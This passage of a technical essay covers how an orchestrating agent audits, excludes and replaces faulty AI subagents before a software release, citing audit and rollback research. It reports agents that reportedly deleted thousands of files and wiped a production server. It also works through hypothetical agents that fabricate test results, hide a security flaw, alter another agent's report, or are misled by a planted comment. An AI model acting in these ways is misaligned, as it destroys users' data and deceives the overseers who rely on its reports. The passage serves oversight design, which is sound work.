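Damage can also happen too fast for an audit to stop it. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted that many of a developer's files. Even with audits every ten seconds, as in Haeberlen and colleagues' experiments, an agent working at the reported speed could delete about 4,700 files between audits. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

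*Cordon* (2026) distinguishes five points at which a system can check an agent: before it plans, when it requests a tool, while the tool runs, before the result takes effect, and afterwards. A later check can draw on more of the agent's behaviour but may come too late to prevent damage. For the release, the best point is just before shipping, when P has all the reports and customers don't yet have the software.

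Permissions and backups address much of the remaining risk. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving enough information before any destructive action to restore the system afterwards, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares an action to compensate for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. *POLAR* objects that nobody can audit the recovery plan in systems like this until after execution. P could reduce this risk by practising how to withdraw a release on a test copy, though withdrawing a release cannot recover data that has already leaked.

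### Replacing an agent with a copy of itself

Exclusion works well when the replacement doesn't share the fault. In another experiment by Haeberlen and colleagues, three computers in a shared email system falsely reported that a stored item didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answers. The system then treated them as if they had left and restored the item to other computers from an archive.

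An exposed computer could escape exclusion by returning under a new name, so PeerReview ties each key to a lasting identity. With subagents, P may cause this problem itself if it ends B's session and starts a new reviewer. The new reviewer may get a new key from the harness but can have the same model and instructions as B.

Whether the restart helps depends on the cause of the fault. If B lost track of its notes in a long session, a fresh copy may do the job properly. If a planted comment misled B, P has to remove the comment as well. If the model tends to conceal flaws, another copy will probably conceal them too, and P needs a different model. Tracing the failure may not reveal the cause, so P can change the model and clean the inputs at the same time. The harness should record the fault under the model and provider as well as the session, so that a restart doesn't erase the history.

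TrustFork offers some support for getting corrections from a different model family. After a correction from a subagent of the same family, the parent still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. However, the parent had also consulted the risky subagent first more often in same-family cases (61.2% against 23.6%), so it may have formed a preference before the correction.

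### Choosing a response in the release check

Suppose the probability that an agent is faulty is *p*. If it is faulty, acting against it avoids damage *D*. If it is correct, acting costs *F*. Acting is worthwhile when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

An alarm from the detector whose alarms are true 8.7% of the time justifies a second review but not dropping the supplier. If a hidden flaw would cause a loss of 100 units and an unnecessary review a loss of 2, P should order the review whenever *p* is above about 2%. If wrongly dropping the supplier would cause a loss of 50 units, and dropping it would avoid the same 100-unit loss, P should drop it only when *p* is above 33%.

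The table applies this reasoning to the four faults, using the rewritten assignment.

| Fault | What P knows | Verdict | P's response | Cost of a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A invents its test results | A signed "412 passed" without a valid receipt | A is exposed | Reject the report, rerun the tests and replace A's session | Very low, since the proof is strong and rerunning the tests takes only machine time |
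| B leaves out a security flaw | D has found a flaw that B didn't report | B remains trusted unless its notes or reasoning mention the flaw | Hold the release, confirm the flaw and have another model review B's other files | High if P drops a careful reviewer for an honest mistake, but low if P only orders another review |
| M changes A's result | A signed "3 failed" and M signed "all passed" | M is exposed | Stop the release, read the original reports and replace M | Very low with both signatures, but high if P relies on A's word alone |
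| C never replies | The deadline has passed | C is suspected | Send a challenge, give the job to another agent and hold the release | The price of a second licence check, or the loss of a good supplier if P cancels its contract |

If P has only M's summary and a rerun of the tests contradicts it, P should stop the release but not expose either A or M as faulty, because P might exclude the agent that worked correctly.

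When P exposes an agent, it should also reconsider that agent's earlier work. If M altered this result, P can't rely on M's summaries of previous releases either, and some of those releases may already have reached customers.
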